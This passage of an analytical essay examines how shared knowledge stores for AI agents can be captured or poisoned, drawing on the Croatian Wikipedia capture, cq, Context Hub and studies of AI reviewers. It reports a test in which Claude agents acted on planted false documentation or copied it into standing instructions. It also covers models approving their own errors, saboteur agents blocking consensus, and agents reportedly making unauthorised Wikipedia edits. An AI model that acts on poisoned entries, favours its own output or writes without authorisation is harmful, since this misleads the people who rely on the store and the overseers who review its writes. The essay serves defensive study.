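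*Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) avoids this problem by searching each page's history for the revision that undid a newcomer's edit. Of 16,381 article edits that Wikipedia had tagged as reverted, 12,666 were undone within 48 hours. Newcomers undid 1,375 of these themselves, usually within about a minute. Other editors took a median of 105 minutes to undo the rest. About a fifth of the tagged edits lasted longer than two days.

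Both sets of figures leave out errors that nobody reverted. Reverts are quickest when the damage is obvious, as when someone replaces a page with insults. A false statement that Alder has lost its certificate looks like any other entry, so a reviewer has to contact the certifying body to find out that it is wrong. Tran and colleagues note that vandalism, hoaxes and disinformation that editors miss at first often stay hidden for long periods. The median of 105 minutes is therefore a reasonable guide to how long crude attacks on a glove store would last, but not to how long careful lies would.

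These times allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of review. Suppose a store receives $b$ harmful edits for every correction of a harmful error. Under review after publication, each harmful edit stays up for $R$ hours. Under review before publication, each correction waits for $W$ hours while the old error stays up. If an hour of either does the same damage and reviewers catch every harmful edit, reviewing first does less harm when

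$$W < bR.$$

With ten harmful edits per correction and $R$ at 1.75 hours, the right-hand side is 17.5 hours. A two-hour queue like the German one would be well worth having, but a 13-day queue would do far more harm than it prevented. A store with few attacks or too few reviewers should publish edits before reviewing them.

A hospital can also add its own delay, without changing the store, by telling its agent to ignore any entry less than two days old. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019) reports that editors reverted 30.3% of article edits by people without accounts between 2008 and 2013, and 35.2% of first edits by account holders. If 30% of new entries are bad and reviewers remove 77% of those within two days, as they did with the newcomers' edits, about 9% of the entries the agent then reads will be bad. The delay also makes the agent less likely to copy a bad entry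 into its own notes, which a reviewer's revert would not change. However, corrections also reach the agent two days late.

### The Croatian and Serbian Wikipedias

All of this assumes that reviewers act in good faith. During Croatian Wikipedia's years of capture, the people with the most power over review were slanting the articles. It had the same software, founding principles and invitation to edit as every other edition. The Serbian edition, which also started in February 2003, attracted similar nationalist pressure and contains nationalist bias too, but no group took over its administration.

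Kharazian and colleagues tried to explain the difference by interviewing 15 people between April and October 2022. Five had worked on the Croatian edition and four on the Serbian. Five had roles across many editions, such as the stewards whom volunteers elect to handle problems anywhere on Wikipedia, and one edited mainly in English. One interview was conducted by email, and the others averaged 67 minutes. The researchers used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from the interviews instead of testing one chosen in advance. They labelled the transcripts line by line, grouped the labels into themes, and returned to the interviews as the themes changed. They concluded that three conditions together made capture likely.

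**Value as a target.** People have little reason to capture a store that has no influence. Kharazian and colleagues report that the Croatian and Serbian editions each had readers on about 4 million devices in an average month, compared with 2 million for the edition in Serbo-Croatian, the older name for the shared language, and 1 million for the Bosnian edition. The Croatian and Serbian editions also had national audiences. One interviewee called the Serbo-Croatian edition a place for "outcasts" who did not belong on the other three, and another described its editors as "refugees" who had tired of the nationalist disputes on those editions. The differences in audience explain why nationalists might have ignored the two smaller projects, but not why they succeeded on one of the larger ones and failed on the other.

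The Wikipedia editions differed early on in bureaucratic openness, or how easily newcomers could gain power. A founder of Serbian Wikipedia recalled that anyone who stayed and edited for a month became an administrator, and after two months became a bureaucrat, a user who can appoint and remove administrators. On Croatian Wikipedia, the founders gradually left between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation took over, whose leader was for a time practically the only active bureaucrat. Another administrator set up private channels on Discord and Telegram and gave positions to friends.

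Two of those friends became checkusers, who are responsible for detecting fake accounts and can see the technical data that reveals when one person is running several accounts. One of them eventually fabricated such data to protect himself, according to a steward the researchers interviewed. Community Data Science Collective's *A new paper on the risk of nationalist governance capture* explains that the group to which both checkusers belonged also ran a network of fake accounts that made its policies appear to have popular support.

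Closed posts also drove people away, which left fewer editors to object. The Serbian edition kept a mixture of views, and one editor estimated that liberals and right-wingers were split about evenly. Kharazian and colleagues cite earlier research in which politically mixed groups of editors wrote better articles on politics, social issues and science than like-minded groups, apparently because they argued for longer. Community Notes, which adds context to posts on X, builds a similar idea into its rules.

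Croatian Wikipedia's organisation was personal rather than formal. Serbian Wikipedia, by contrast, had written rules for appointing and removing administrators, and detailed rules on when they could block someone. Users could vote on administrators only if their account was at least three months old and had a certain number of recent edits, which made fake accounts harder to use. As late as June 2021, Croatian Wikipedia's page about administrators had no procedure for removing one. An interviewee compared its administrators to "medieval lords" whose only worry was that another administrator might argue with them.

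Despite the lack of rules, the group invoked rules against its critics. One administrator cited a policy against hate speech when blocking an editor who had pointed out the far-right bias. Another editor's work on gay rights and related subjects was repeatedly removed on grounds of language or style. Serbia also had a formal Wikimedia chapter, a local non-profit that supports Wikipedia. The chapter did not control the content of articles, but its legal obligations and public events drew more attention from outsiders.

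In the resulting model, a valuable project is at the highest risk of capture when its positions of power are closed and it is run by personal rule. The risk is low when those positions are open and the rules are formal, and in between when a project has only one of these protections. Openness counts as a protection in the model even though it also lets in people who mean harm. The Croatian edition let anyone edit an article, but its positions of power were closed, and the group that held them decided which edits survived and who could join the group.

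### What fifteen interviews can support

The interviews are good evidence of how the group kept control. Interviewees who had edited at different times and on different projects described the same closed posts and private decisions, and the researchers found the same themes in machine translations of public discussions. The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia's parent organisation, had separately concluded in 2021 that an ideologically aligned group had captured the project.

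They are much weaker evidence that these three conditions caused the difference, because the explanation depends mainly on two editions that also differed in other ways. Serbian has about 7.3 million native speakers and Croatian about 4.9 million, and the Serbian edition averaged 318 active editors a month from 2016, compared with 181 on the Croatian one. The capture itself probably widened the gap in editors, which makes those counts hard to interpret. The missing rules could also be a result of the capture. Kharazian and colleagues treat weak rules as an early opening for the group, but a group that already controlled the edition had every reason not to write a procedure for removing itself.

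The choice of interviewees may also have shaped the account. None of the researchers speaks the languages fluently, so they needed interviewees who spoke English. Most of those who agreed regarded capture as a serious threat, and two former administrators who were said to have played central roles did not reply. Someone who had supported the group might have explained its blocks differently. Kharazian and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and leave later work to test whether the pattern holds elsewhere. They mention public allegations about the Azerbaijani edition that resemble the Croatian case, including private channels and abusive blocks, but did not investigate them.

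The study therefore doesn't show how likely capture is, or whether an election rule would reduce the risk more than easier promotion would. A shared glove store would be a valuable target, because whoever controlled it could influence the purchases of 200 hospitals. Drawing on the study, a hospital could ask how many reviewers joined in the past year, who admitted them, and whether any reviewer has ever been removed through a written procedure. It could also ask who looks for fake accounts and who checks that person's work.

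Some of this applies almost directly to agents, since an agent store would have administrators too. The number of contributors is less comparable, because one company can run thousands of agents, each with its own account and a record of useful small edits. A rule based on three months of activity would therefore deter Birch less than it deterred people who had to type each edit themselves. Wikipedia has a rule against machine-written contributions, but a store that exists for agents to write in can hardly adopt the same one.

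### How cq is supposed to work

Mozilla.ai, a company set up by the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, is building a store of this kind, called *cq*, for agents that write software. It compares *cq* to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and states the principle that knowledge "earns trust through use, not authority." An agent that discovers an undocumented fault in a program can record it so that other agents don't have to find it again.

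*Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026) sets out the design. The basic entry is a knowledge unit, a structured note about a single lesson, with a short summary, a fuller explanation, a recommended action, its provenance and a confidence score. In Wilson's example, a payment company's software reports success even when it has refused a request, so the recommended action is to check the reply for an error message. The sample unit lists 847 confirmations from 312 organisations, but these numbers only illustrate the format.

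Units are held in three tiers: a local store for each agent, a private store that an organisation can share among its agents, and a public commons open to all. A unit moves up by nomination. Human reviewers check whether it is accurate, safe, useful to others and neutral between vendors. They may accept it, reject it with a reason, or combine it with similar nominations into a more general unit. The nominating organisation keeps its own copy whatever the reviewers decide. If the hospital's agents had learned to check Birch's delivery dates, they would keep that lesson even during a slow or hostile public review.

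After that, agents that use a unit confirm that it worked or flag it as wrong or out of date. A unit's confidence score rises with confirmations and starts to fall after 90 days without one. Wilson wants the score to depend on how many separate organisations have confirmed a unit, so that three agents from three organisations may count for more than 800 agents from two.

The earlier figures for approvers show why. Suppose an organisation confirms 90% of sound units and 20% of false ones. Each independent confirmation then multiplies the odds that a unit is sound by $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$. Starting from even odds, $m$ independent confirmations give

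$$\text{odds} = 4.5^m.$$

Three organisations raise the odds to about 91 to 1, but 800 agents from two organisations raise them to only about 20 to 1 if the agents are repeating two judgements. Counting all 800 separately would make a unit appear practically certain even if both companies were mistaken. Birch might try to exploit the better rule by registering a dozen small firms, so Wilson proposes verified identities and a check for contributors who supply an unusual share of entries on one subject. He rejects relying mainly on deposits that contributors forfeit for bad entries, because a rich company could treat the loss as an advertising cost.

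Confirmation through use works better for software than for gloves. An agent that follows advice about an error message usually finds out within seconds whether its program runs. An agent that buys from Birch after reading in a unit that Birch is safest does not learn whether that is true when the gloves arrive on time, but it may confirm the unit anyway. The fall in confidence after 90 days would expose a store that nobody was maintaining, which Grokipedia's design did not do. But it would also lower the score of a true warning about a rare defect while a popular mistake kept collecting confirmations.

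### Who can write to cq's public commons

Most of this is still only planned. Mozilla.ai has released software that lets agents query, propose, confirm and flag units, and lets people review what their own agents propose. The company introduced cq in late March 2026 and later launched a hosted service. Its announcement, *cq exchange*, describes the service as a private space for each user and a public commons that any agent can query.

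At launch, only Mozilla.ai's staff could add to the commons. The company wrote that it was building a way for outsiders to nominate units, and acknowledged that a shared store "cannot stay relevant" if the company's staff supply everything. It does not appear to have opened nominations since. Its product page, *Shared Knowledge for AI Coding Agents*, says knowledge stays in users' private space until they approve it, but does not mention a way to move it from there to the commons.

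In practice, the public part of cq has a single operator, although its design calls for open contribution with review. This is a sensible way to begin, since a commons needs content to attract users and review to keep out spam. Unlike Grokipedia's readers, cq's users can also export their own units or run the whole system on their own servers if they want to leave. But cq doesn't yet show whether open contribution works for agents, because no outsider has had to persuade a reviewer and no reviewer has had to reject a plausible unit from a company like Birch.

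### Context Hub's open gate

The computer scientist Andrew Ng introduced Context Hub as a store of documentation for programming agents, which often work from outdated knowledge of how to use other companies' software. Anyone can propose a document on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to add it to the store. Agents then fetch the document when they need it. Much as on German Wikipedia, reviewers check contributions before publication, but an agent may act on a document without any person reading it again.

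In March 2026, LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* reported an audit of how agents handle a bad document from the store. Its author, Mickey Shmueli, developed LAP, a rival service that takes no contributions from the public, so he had a commercial interest in finding fault with open contribution. He discloses this and describes his procedure in enough detail for others to repeat it. He ran 240 tests, 80 on each of three Anthropic Claude models, using two documents that recommended nonexistent software.

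| Model | Runs that used the false advice in the project's code or software list | Runs that copied it into the project's standing instructions | Runs with a warning to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 80 | 71 | 0 |
| Sonnet | 35 | 46 | 38 |
| Opus | 0 | 15 | 39 |

Opus, the most capable of the three, never used the advice in its code, but in 15 runs it copied the advice into the standing instructions that later agents on the same project would read. Those copies would remain even if the maintainers deleted the document. Sonnet sometimes warned the user about the advice and followed it in the same run, so a warning doesn't guarantee that an agent has disregarded an entry.

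Shmueli tested the agents but not the reviewers. He served the false documents from a local copy and never submitted them to Context Hub, which spared real users but gave maintainers no chance to reject them. He also told the agents to follow the steps in the documentation, and they might have failed less often if he had told them to be more sceptical. Later models may also behave differently.

In the public record of proposals, he found that maintainers merged documentation quickly and that some core members merged their own. Three proposals to fix security problems were still open without a review. In a comment quoted in SC Media's *New Context Hub service potentially exploitable in AI supply chain attacks*, he said he had found no sign of automatic scanning but could not be certain what happened internally. The neglected security fixes are more troubling, since they suggest that maintainers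 had time for new entries but not for making the store safer. But the record covers only the project's first weeks, and the maintainers may have caught up since.

An unverified count from the same period has 58 merges among 97 closed proposals, or about 60%. That may sound lenient, but an acceptance rate depends on what people submit as well as on how reviewers judge it. In the notation used earlier for committees, the expected rate is

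$$\alpha h_1 + (1-\alpha)h_2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of sound proposals, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the shares of sound and bad proposals that reviewers accept. Careful reviewers who accept 95% of sound documents and 2% of bad ones would merge about 60% if 62% of the documents were sound. Lenient reviewers who accept every sound document and half of the bad ones would also merge 60%, if only 20% were sound. So would reviewers who read nothing and approved six in ten at random.

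As a loose comparison, Wikipedia's editors let about 65% to 70% of newcomers' edits stand from 2008 to 2013, so a 60% acceptance rate is not unusual for an open project. But a whole document is harder to judge than a small edit, and some of Context Hub's merged proposals came from its own team. Closed proposals may also include duplicates and withdrawn proposals, while proposals that nobody has reviewed stay open and aren't counted.

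Context Hub's maintainers could measure their review directly by having an outsider submit a mix of sound documents and harmless false ones over several months. The individual reviewers would not know which were which, and the outsider would withdraw any false document before it reached users. The share of each kind that passed would give $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the dates would show how long a sound correction had to wait.

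## Whether AI systems can review the writes

Someone has to read the proposals under any of the four arrangements, and agents may produce far more of them than people can read. If 200 hospitals each have an agent that proposes ten entries a day, reading each day's 2,000 entries at five minutes each takes 167 hours, or full-time work for about 21 people. Without enough reviewers, whoever runs the store must let proposals wait, limit how many are accepted for review, or have AI models review them.

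The main objection to machine review is about power as well as accuracy. If one company's model decides what enters the store, that company may hold the write access in practice, whatever the store's rules are. The company could change those decisions by updating its model, and the hospitals might not notice.

### The case for machine review

The simplest argument for AI review is cost. If a model's review costs five cents and a person paid $40 an hour takes five minutes, reviewing 2,000 proposals costs $100 by machine and about $6,700 by hand. A model also works through public holidays and can decide within minutes, as Grok usually did on Grokipedia.

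A model can also apply one written standard to every entry, while a human reviewer's attention fades by the end of the day. The hospitals could rerun last year's decisions under a new standard to see which would change.

Some checks need no judgement. A program can look up Alder's certificate number in the certifying body's register, or run a proposed ranking procedure on five years of old records and report how the order of suppliers changes. If someone proposed counting only the recalls ordered by a regulator, the program would show Birch moving to the top. These checks are the strongest part of the case because the hospitals can inspect the program instead of trusting a model's opinion. But such a program can't decide whether to believe an inspector's unusual report.

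Consistency also has a drawback. Human reviewers would see repeated attempts, but if Birch can use the same reviewing model, it can test different wordings in private and submit only one that passes. If each wording of a false entry has an independent 1% chance of acceptance, 300 attempts give Birch a 95% chance of finding one that passes.

An AI reviewer can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed a course assignment in which 53 participants asked OpenAI models hard science questions, 50 times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. Both models were released in 2025, so the error rates are probably out of date, but a hospital still shouldn't treat a model's repeated answer as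 a second opinion.

### Grok's review of its own proposals

Grokipedia is the largest example of a model reviewing writes. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) presents a Tow Center analysis published in February. Grok's own suggestions rose sharply in December and overtook those from readers, reaching more than three-quarters of the total. Grok accepted two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from readers. If these figures cover the same period, Grok both proposed and approved about 74% of the accepted changes.

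Some of Grok's rejections were reasonable. After the US politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez refused an interview with a Fox News host, Grok suggested adding the episode to her entry. It then rejected the suggestion, as a human editor might well have done, on the grounds that a minor personal conflict would distract from more notable events.

The acceptance rates don't show how accurate the decisions were. Grok may have judged its own suggestions more strictly than readers' suggestions, or its own may have been worse, since many seemed to come from trending topics and daily news on X.

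*Verification Mirage* (2026) gives more direct evidence about self-review from an experiment with medical images. Each of six models judged wrong answers produced by all six. Even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how readily the judges accepted each model's errors, every judge was more likely to accept a wrong answer it had produced itself. Entries about gloves differ from medical images, but a store can easily avoid the risk by not letting a model review its own proposals.

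That precaution wouldn't remove the maker's power. xAI makes Grok and runs the encyclopedia, so it can influence both the proposals and the decisions. CJR cites a New York Times analysis that found Musk had manipulated Grok's responses case by case. When Grok stopped deciding suggestions in April, no other reviewer could take over. A hospital could protect itself by running a model with published weights on its own servers. The maker then couldn't alter the reviewer or switch it off, although any bias from its training would remain.

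### How often different models make the same mistake

A store could instead ask several companies' models to vote. How much this helps depends on whether they make different mistakes. If $n$ reviewers have an average correlation $\rho$ between their errors, they provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent reviewers. With $\rho=0$ this is $n$, and with $\rho=1$ it is 1, however many reviewers vote.

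*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this correlation by asking models which of two answers was better. The table gives the results for 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set in which the better answer is known. The "leading models" are OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent reviewers | Accuracy of majority vote |
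|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| Three leading models | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six Gemini and leading models with the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models made few errors, but they shared errors 7.7 times as often as independent reviewers would. Using different companies' models therefore gave little protection. An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. Adding weaker models made the panel more independent but its majority vote less accurate. The panel that best judges ordinary proposals may therefore offer less protection against an attack designed to fool one of its members.

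The earlier example of a three-of-five committee shows what such a correlation could cost. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false entries. Suppose also that with probability $\rho$ all five make the same decision, and otherwise they decide independently. The committee then accepts a share

$$0.20\rho + 0.058(1-\rho)$$

of false entries. With $\rho=0.56$ this is about 14%, compared with 5.8% for independent reviewers and 20% for a single model. Five copies of one model would have a correlation close to 1, so the shared model would act as the common cause that defeats a quorum. The same problem affects cq's confirmation scores, because three organisations whose agents all use one model may be repeating a single judgement.

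*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, much as a reviewer might compare an entry with an inspection report. The correct answer was the majority opinion of 100 people. On the 319 of 1,000 questions where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent models with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

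Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth about twice as many independent votes as panels of AI systems. This probably overstates people's advantage, because Kohli drew each simulated person's answers separately from the pooled responses to each question. That would remove any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. The human majority also defined which answers counted as correct.

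Disagreement between models may be more useful than agreement. A perfectly accurate human reviewer who checked every question on which Kohli's models disagreed would have caught about nine-tenths of the panel's errors, but would have had to read 68% of the questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on the majority. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a vote could not identify which.

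A store's operators could choose reviewing models that write differently from one another, since such models may share fewer errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by compressing pairs of models' texts together, which saves more space when the texts share more patterns. They then measured how often each pair chose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests, on a scale where 0 is the rate expected by chance. The score fell from 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike to 0.086 for those that wrote most differently. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing such pairs leads to better joint decisions.

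### What a second reviewer finds

Reviewing writes to a store is closer to looking for mistakes in a document than to voting on answers. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. According to the study's records, Claude Opus 4.6 had written all of them. The reviewers were the same Claude model, two Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

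Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, a model from another developer, together found 56.7%. This was not significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews found, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its independence from Claude. The weakest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the model that had written the documents.

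Most of the text in one set of Song's supposed reviews also appeared in the script that saved the files. Song excluded that set but could not verify the other reviews by the Claude model. The broad result is still plausible, and even the better pair missed 43% of the planted errors. Song did not test human reviewers, who might have missed more.

### Groups of agents that have to agree

Machine reviewers may also have to agree on a single text, as an editorial board does when it words a ruling. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested this kind of agreement with a simple game. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50. In each round, every agent announced a number and gave a reason for it, and the game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop. They succeeded if all the honest agents had settled on the same number and at least one honest agent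 had started with it. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number.

Even without a saboteur, only 41.6% of 600 games succeeded. The agents ran on two small Alibaba models. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 15.8% of games and Qwen3-14B in 67.4%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. The larger model did worse when its instructions warned that some agents might be malicious, even though none were.

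Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four saboteurs to a group of eight honest agents running on the larger model. One saboteur was enough to make agreement collapse. The groups rarely settled on a wrong number, and most failures came from running out of rounds. In a knowledge store, this would mean that saboteurs block new writes rather than control what is written.

These models are far weaker than the leading ones, and the saboteurs followed only one strategy. The game also differs from a quorum, in which approvers vote on a fixed text and ordinary software counts the votes. If three of five approvers must agree, one obstructive approver can't block a write. The result is a better reason to avoid open-ended negotiation among agents than to avoid machine approvers.

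In another design, agents score competing answers instead of negotiating. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), worker agents answer a question separately, and evaluator agents score every answer. Software combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from all the scores, so a few extreme scores have little effect. The workers were small Qwen3 and Gemma3 models. The evaluators were larger Qwen3 models and Claude, Gemini and GPT models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o.

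On 100 test questions, the highest-scoring answer was right 71 times. Jo and Park compare this with 64 for a two-thirds quorum and 50 for a simple majority, where agents vote on one leader's answer. They estimated both figures without having agents vote. They assumed that the leader's answer would rank about a third of the way down the list under the first rule and halfway down under the second, in each case the lowest rank at which it could pass. Many leaders' answers would rank higher, so the comparison favours scoring.

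In one example with eight honest evaluators, the system chose a correct answer when six dishonest ones joined, but not when seven did. The dishonest answer contained advertisements, which made it easy to recognise. A well-written lie about Alder's certificate would be a harder test. Scoring could still help in choosing between rival versions of an entry, if the evaluators could also reject them all.

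### Wikipedia's limits on machine editing

Wikipedia's volunteers have tried to reduce the amount of machine-written text instead of automating its review. Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026) describes the rule they adopted in March. An earlier version only told editors not to use AI to create articles "from scratch". The new rule also covers rewriting, but still allows some use of AI in copy-editing and translation. Counting the machine-written text that editors remove would not show how well the rule works, because the count would miss any text they mistook for human writing.

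Enforcement also takes volunteers' time. Gizmodo describes an AI agent that Wikipedia's editors banned. Its operator called the ban an overreaction and objected to the editors' efforts to identify him. He also admitted that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience, so the agent was not fully independent of him.

Wikipedia allows edits by bots that their operators have disclosed and the community has approved (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found edits by agents it believes OpenAI ran, and that nobody had sought approval for them. According to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026), almost all the edits were tests in sandboxes, or practice areas, and none appeared on pages that general readers see.

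A few of the edits targeted the settings of a citation tool. The foundation called these "potentially malicious" and believes the agents were trying to use the tool to fetch data from other sites. Even a few such edits matter, since they could change how a site works without changing any article. The foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

The agents also made millions of automated requests, which the foundation thinks may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the activity with the foundation but had not independently verified that its agents contributed to the outage, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*.

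The episode is good evidence that agents may attempt unauthorised writes, but it doesn't show how well a model would review proposals. The glove store could adopt Wikipedia's approach to bots by requiring every agent to register under an accountable organisation and limiting how many proposals each organisation may submit. This would leave reviewers, human or AI, with fewer proposals to read.

### A trial of human, machine and mixed review

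None of these studies compares people, models and mixed teams on the same stream of proposed writes. The hospitals could run such a trial with several thousand proposals, including facts, lessons, procedures and corrections to existing entries. Experts would first establish which were sound. People alone, models alone and a mixed team would then each review every proposal. In the mixed team, models would decide the clear cases and people would decide the rest.

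The trial would measure how many false entries each group accepted, how many sound entries it rejected, and how long each decision took. It would need roughly a thousand false entries to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between accepting 5% and 8% of them. The human reviewers would also need a realistic workload, since people who read 20 proposals a day may be far more careful than people who read hundreds.

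A single figure can combine the three measurements. It uses the earlier notation for committees ($\alpha$ for the share of sound proposals, $h$ for acceptance rates, $z$ for benefit and harm), plus $W$ for the average wait in days and $d$ for the cost of delaying a sound entry by a day. The expected loss per proposal is

$$(1-\alpha)h_2z_2 + \alpha(1-h_1)z_1 + \alpha h_1 dW.$$

Suppose 80% of proposed entries are sound, and people and models each accept 95% of those. People accept 5% of false entries and take ten days to decide, while models accept 10% and decide immediately. If each day of delay reduces a sound entry's value by 2% of the original, models do better when a false entry does less than about 15 times as much harm as a sound one does good, and people do better above that ratio. A hospital might reasonably use models to review delivery records and people to review sedative doses.

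The trial should also include an attacker who can study the reviewing models and revise false entries until they pass, because a fixed set of errors would not show whether the models can be fooled this way. An update from a model's maker can change the model's decisions, so the hospitals would need to run a smaller version of the trial after each update, using proposals the maker has never seen.

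## Who controls the rules, and recovery after capture

Suppose the 200 hospitals finish that trial and choose a mixed team of people and models to review proposals. If the software firm that hosts the glove store can amend the rules alone, it can overrule that choice the next day and put one of its own employees in charge of every write.

A host can overrule the curators, the people or bodies who decide on writes. It can lower the approval requirement from three of five approvers to one, replace the approvers, or switch the store off. A quorum, board or community that can't prevent this has only delegated power, which lasts as long as the host allows.

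In the earlier three-of-five example, an attacker had a 0.0086 chance of capturing the store through its approvers. If the host can change the rule by itself and has a 0.1 chance of being compromised, the probability of capture becomes

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.0086 \approx 0.11.$$

That is slightly worse than having the host decide everything, because an attacker can now go through either the host or the approvers. Signatures that the host can't forge reduce the risk, but only if the hospitals run the program that checks them. Even then, the host can still close the store.

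The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, has closed Wikinews, a news site written by volunteers. According to The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newsletter, a public consultation in 2024 concluded that Wikinews had too few readers and contributors to be viable. A task force advised the Foundation's trustees in November 2025 to close it permanently, and the closure took full effect in March 2026. The reasons were sensible and the process was slow and public, but the host held the power to close the site.

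Hosts also depend on their curators. The Register's *Wikipedia editors plot strike and banner sabotage after Wikimedia layoffs* reports that editors discussed a strike and other protests after the Foundation laid off staff in 2026. The editors have some leverage because volunteers maintain much of Wikipedia's moderation infrastructure. A glove store reviewed by AI models would lack this protection, since its host could replace the reviewers overnight.

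### A charter that needs outside consent

The hospitals could write the approval rule into a charter that the host can't amend alone. An amendment might need the consent of the host and two-thirds of the hospitals. The US health department faced no such requirement when it rewrote its vaccine committee's charter.

In early 2024, Wikimedia's editors voted on a similar charter for a committee that oversees the code of conduct on all Wikimedia projects. According to Wikimedia's *Universal Code of Conduct/Coordinating Committee/Charter/Voter information*, 1,249 voters supported it, 420 opposed it and 69 chose neither. Such a vote gives a committee a source of authority besides the host, but it protects the committee later only if amendments also need the voters' consent.

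A charter can't stop the host's staff from changing entries, because they have the passwords. If the host breaks the charter, the hospitals can go to court, but by then the agents may be acting on altered entries. The hospitals therefore also need a way to carry on without the host.

Strict amendment rules can also preserve bad rules, even in a store that nobody has captured. An essay in The Signpost (2026) argues that Wikipedia's policies are more conservative than its editors realise, largely because the community still makes decisions in a twenty-year-old format. If the glove charter required a person to read every entry and the number of entries grew tenfold, just over a third of the hospitals could keep that requirement in place while the queue lengthened.

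### Outside copies and the right to fork

If each hospital downloads the glove store every night, the host can't destroy more than a day's entries by switching it off. Copies of the full history also reveal later changes to old records, as the Tow Center's copy of Grokipedia's log did. But without curators, a copy stays as it was on the day it was made.

A **fork** is a copy that continues under new curators. To create one, the hospitals need legal permission to reuse the entries, a complete copy, and people willing to maintain it. They also have to persuade others to use it. The right to fork may restrain a host even if nobody uses it, because capturing a store is worth less if its readers can leave within a week.

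The Croatian Wikipedia began with something close to a fork. The Serbo-Croatian edition opened in January 2002, and the Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian editions followed over the next 13 months. Smallbones's *Croatian Wikipedia* describes the newer editions as separating from the Serbo-Croatian one, which stayed open. The new editions served national variants of a shared language and weren't an escape from bad curators, so the case is better evidence of how a split affects a community than of whether a fork can free a project from capture.

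The new Croatian edition soon outgrew the old Serbo-Croatian one, which from 2016 averaged 40 active editors a month, less than a quarter of the Croatian figure. But nationalists captured the Croatian edition despite its size. An outside expert commissioned by the Foundation concluded that the split had let each community sort itself by political viewpoint, and that this lost them the variety of editors that had kept articles balanced elsewhere.

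The Serbo-Croatian edition later gave some disaffected editors a place to work, but few readers followed them there. One editor told Kharazian and colleagues that it was "invisible" to most Croatian internet users because search engines prioritized the national editions.

With agents, readers could move to a fork more easily. A hospital can point its agent to a different store by changing one setting, if it controls that setting and knows about the capture. The bigger problem would be that fewer people look for errors. The 200 hospitals in the earlier example noticed a false entry in 1.2 weeks on average. If only 20 of them moved to a fork, they would need about 5.5 weeks. Birch could also pay for its own fork, which lists Birch as the safest supplier, and offer it to hospitals for free.

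Keeping a community in one project doesn't necessarily protect it from capture either. Chinese Wikipedia chose early on to serve several regions through one project, with automatic conversion between scripts and a policy against favouring any region. In *Croatian takeover was enabled by "lack of bureaucratic openness"*, Bri and Bayer wonder whether similar measures might have helped in the Croatian case, but they also note that the Foundation banned several Chinese Wikipedia administrators in 2021 over concerns about infiltration.

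### How the Croatian capture ended

Croatian Wikipedia recovered because people outside it had the power to remove its administrators. Editors began complaining in about 2007, and critical news stories appeared from 2010. In 2013 volunteers raised the edition's far-right propaganda in a public discussion, called a request for comment, on Meta-Wiki, where people from all Wikimedia projects coordinate. The administrators stayed in power for about another seven years.

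By 2020 many of the administrators had lost their positions, which Kharazian and colleagues attribute largely to volunteer editors. Wikipedia's elected stewards formally removed the administrators. The Wikipedian originally credited the Foundation in *The Fight for Hebrew Wikipedia* but later issued a correction. A reader commented beneath the article that the stewards acted after learning that some of the group's leaders had seriously manipulated votes. In November 2020, another request for comment ended in a global ban for the group's leader, whom one participant accused of running an "army of socks" (fake accounts).

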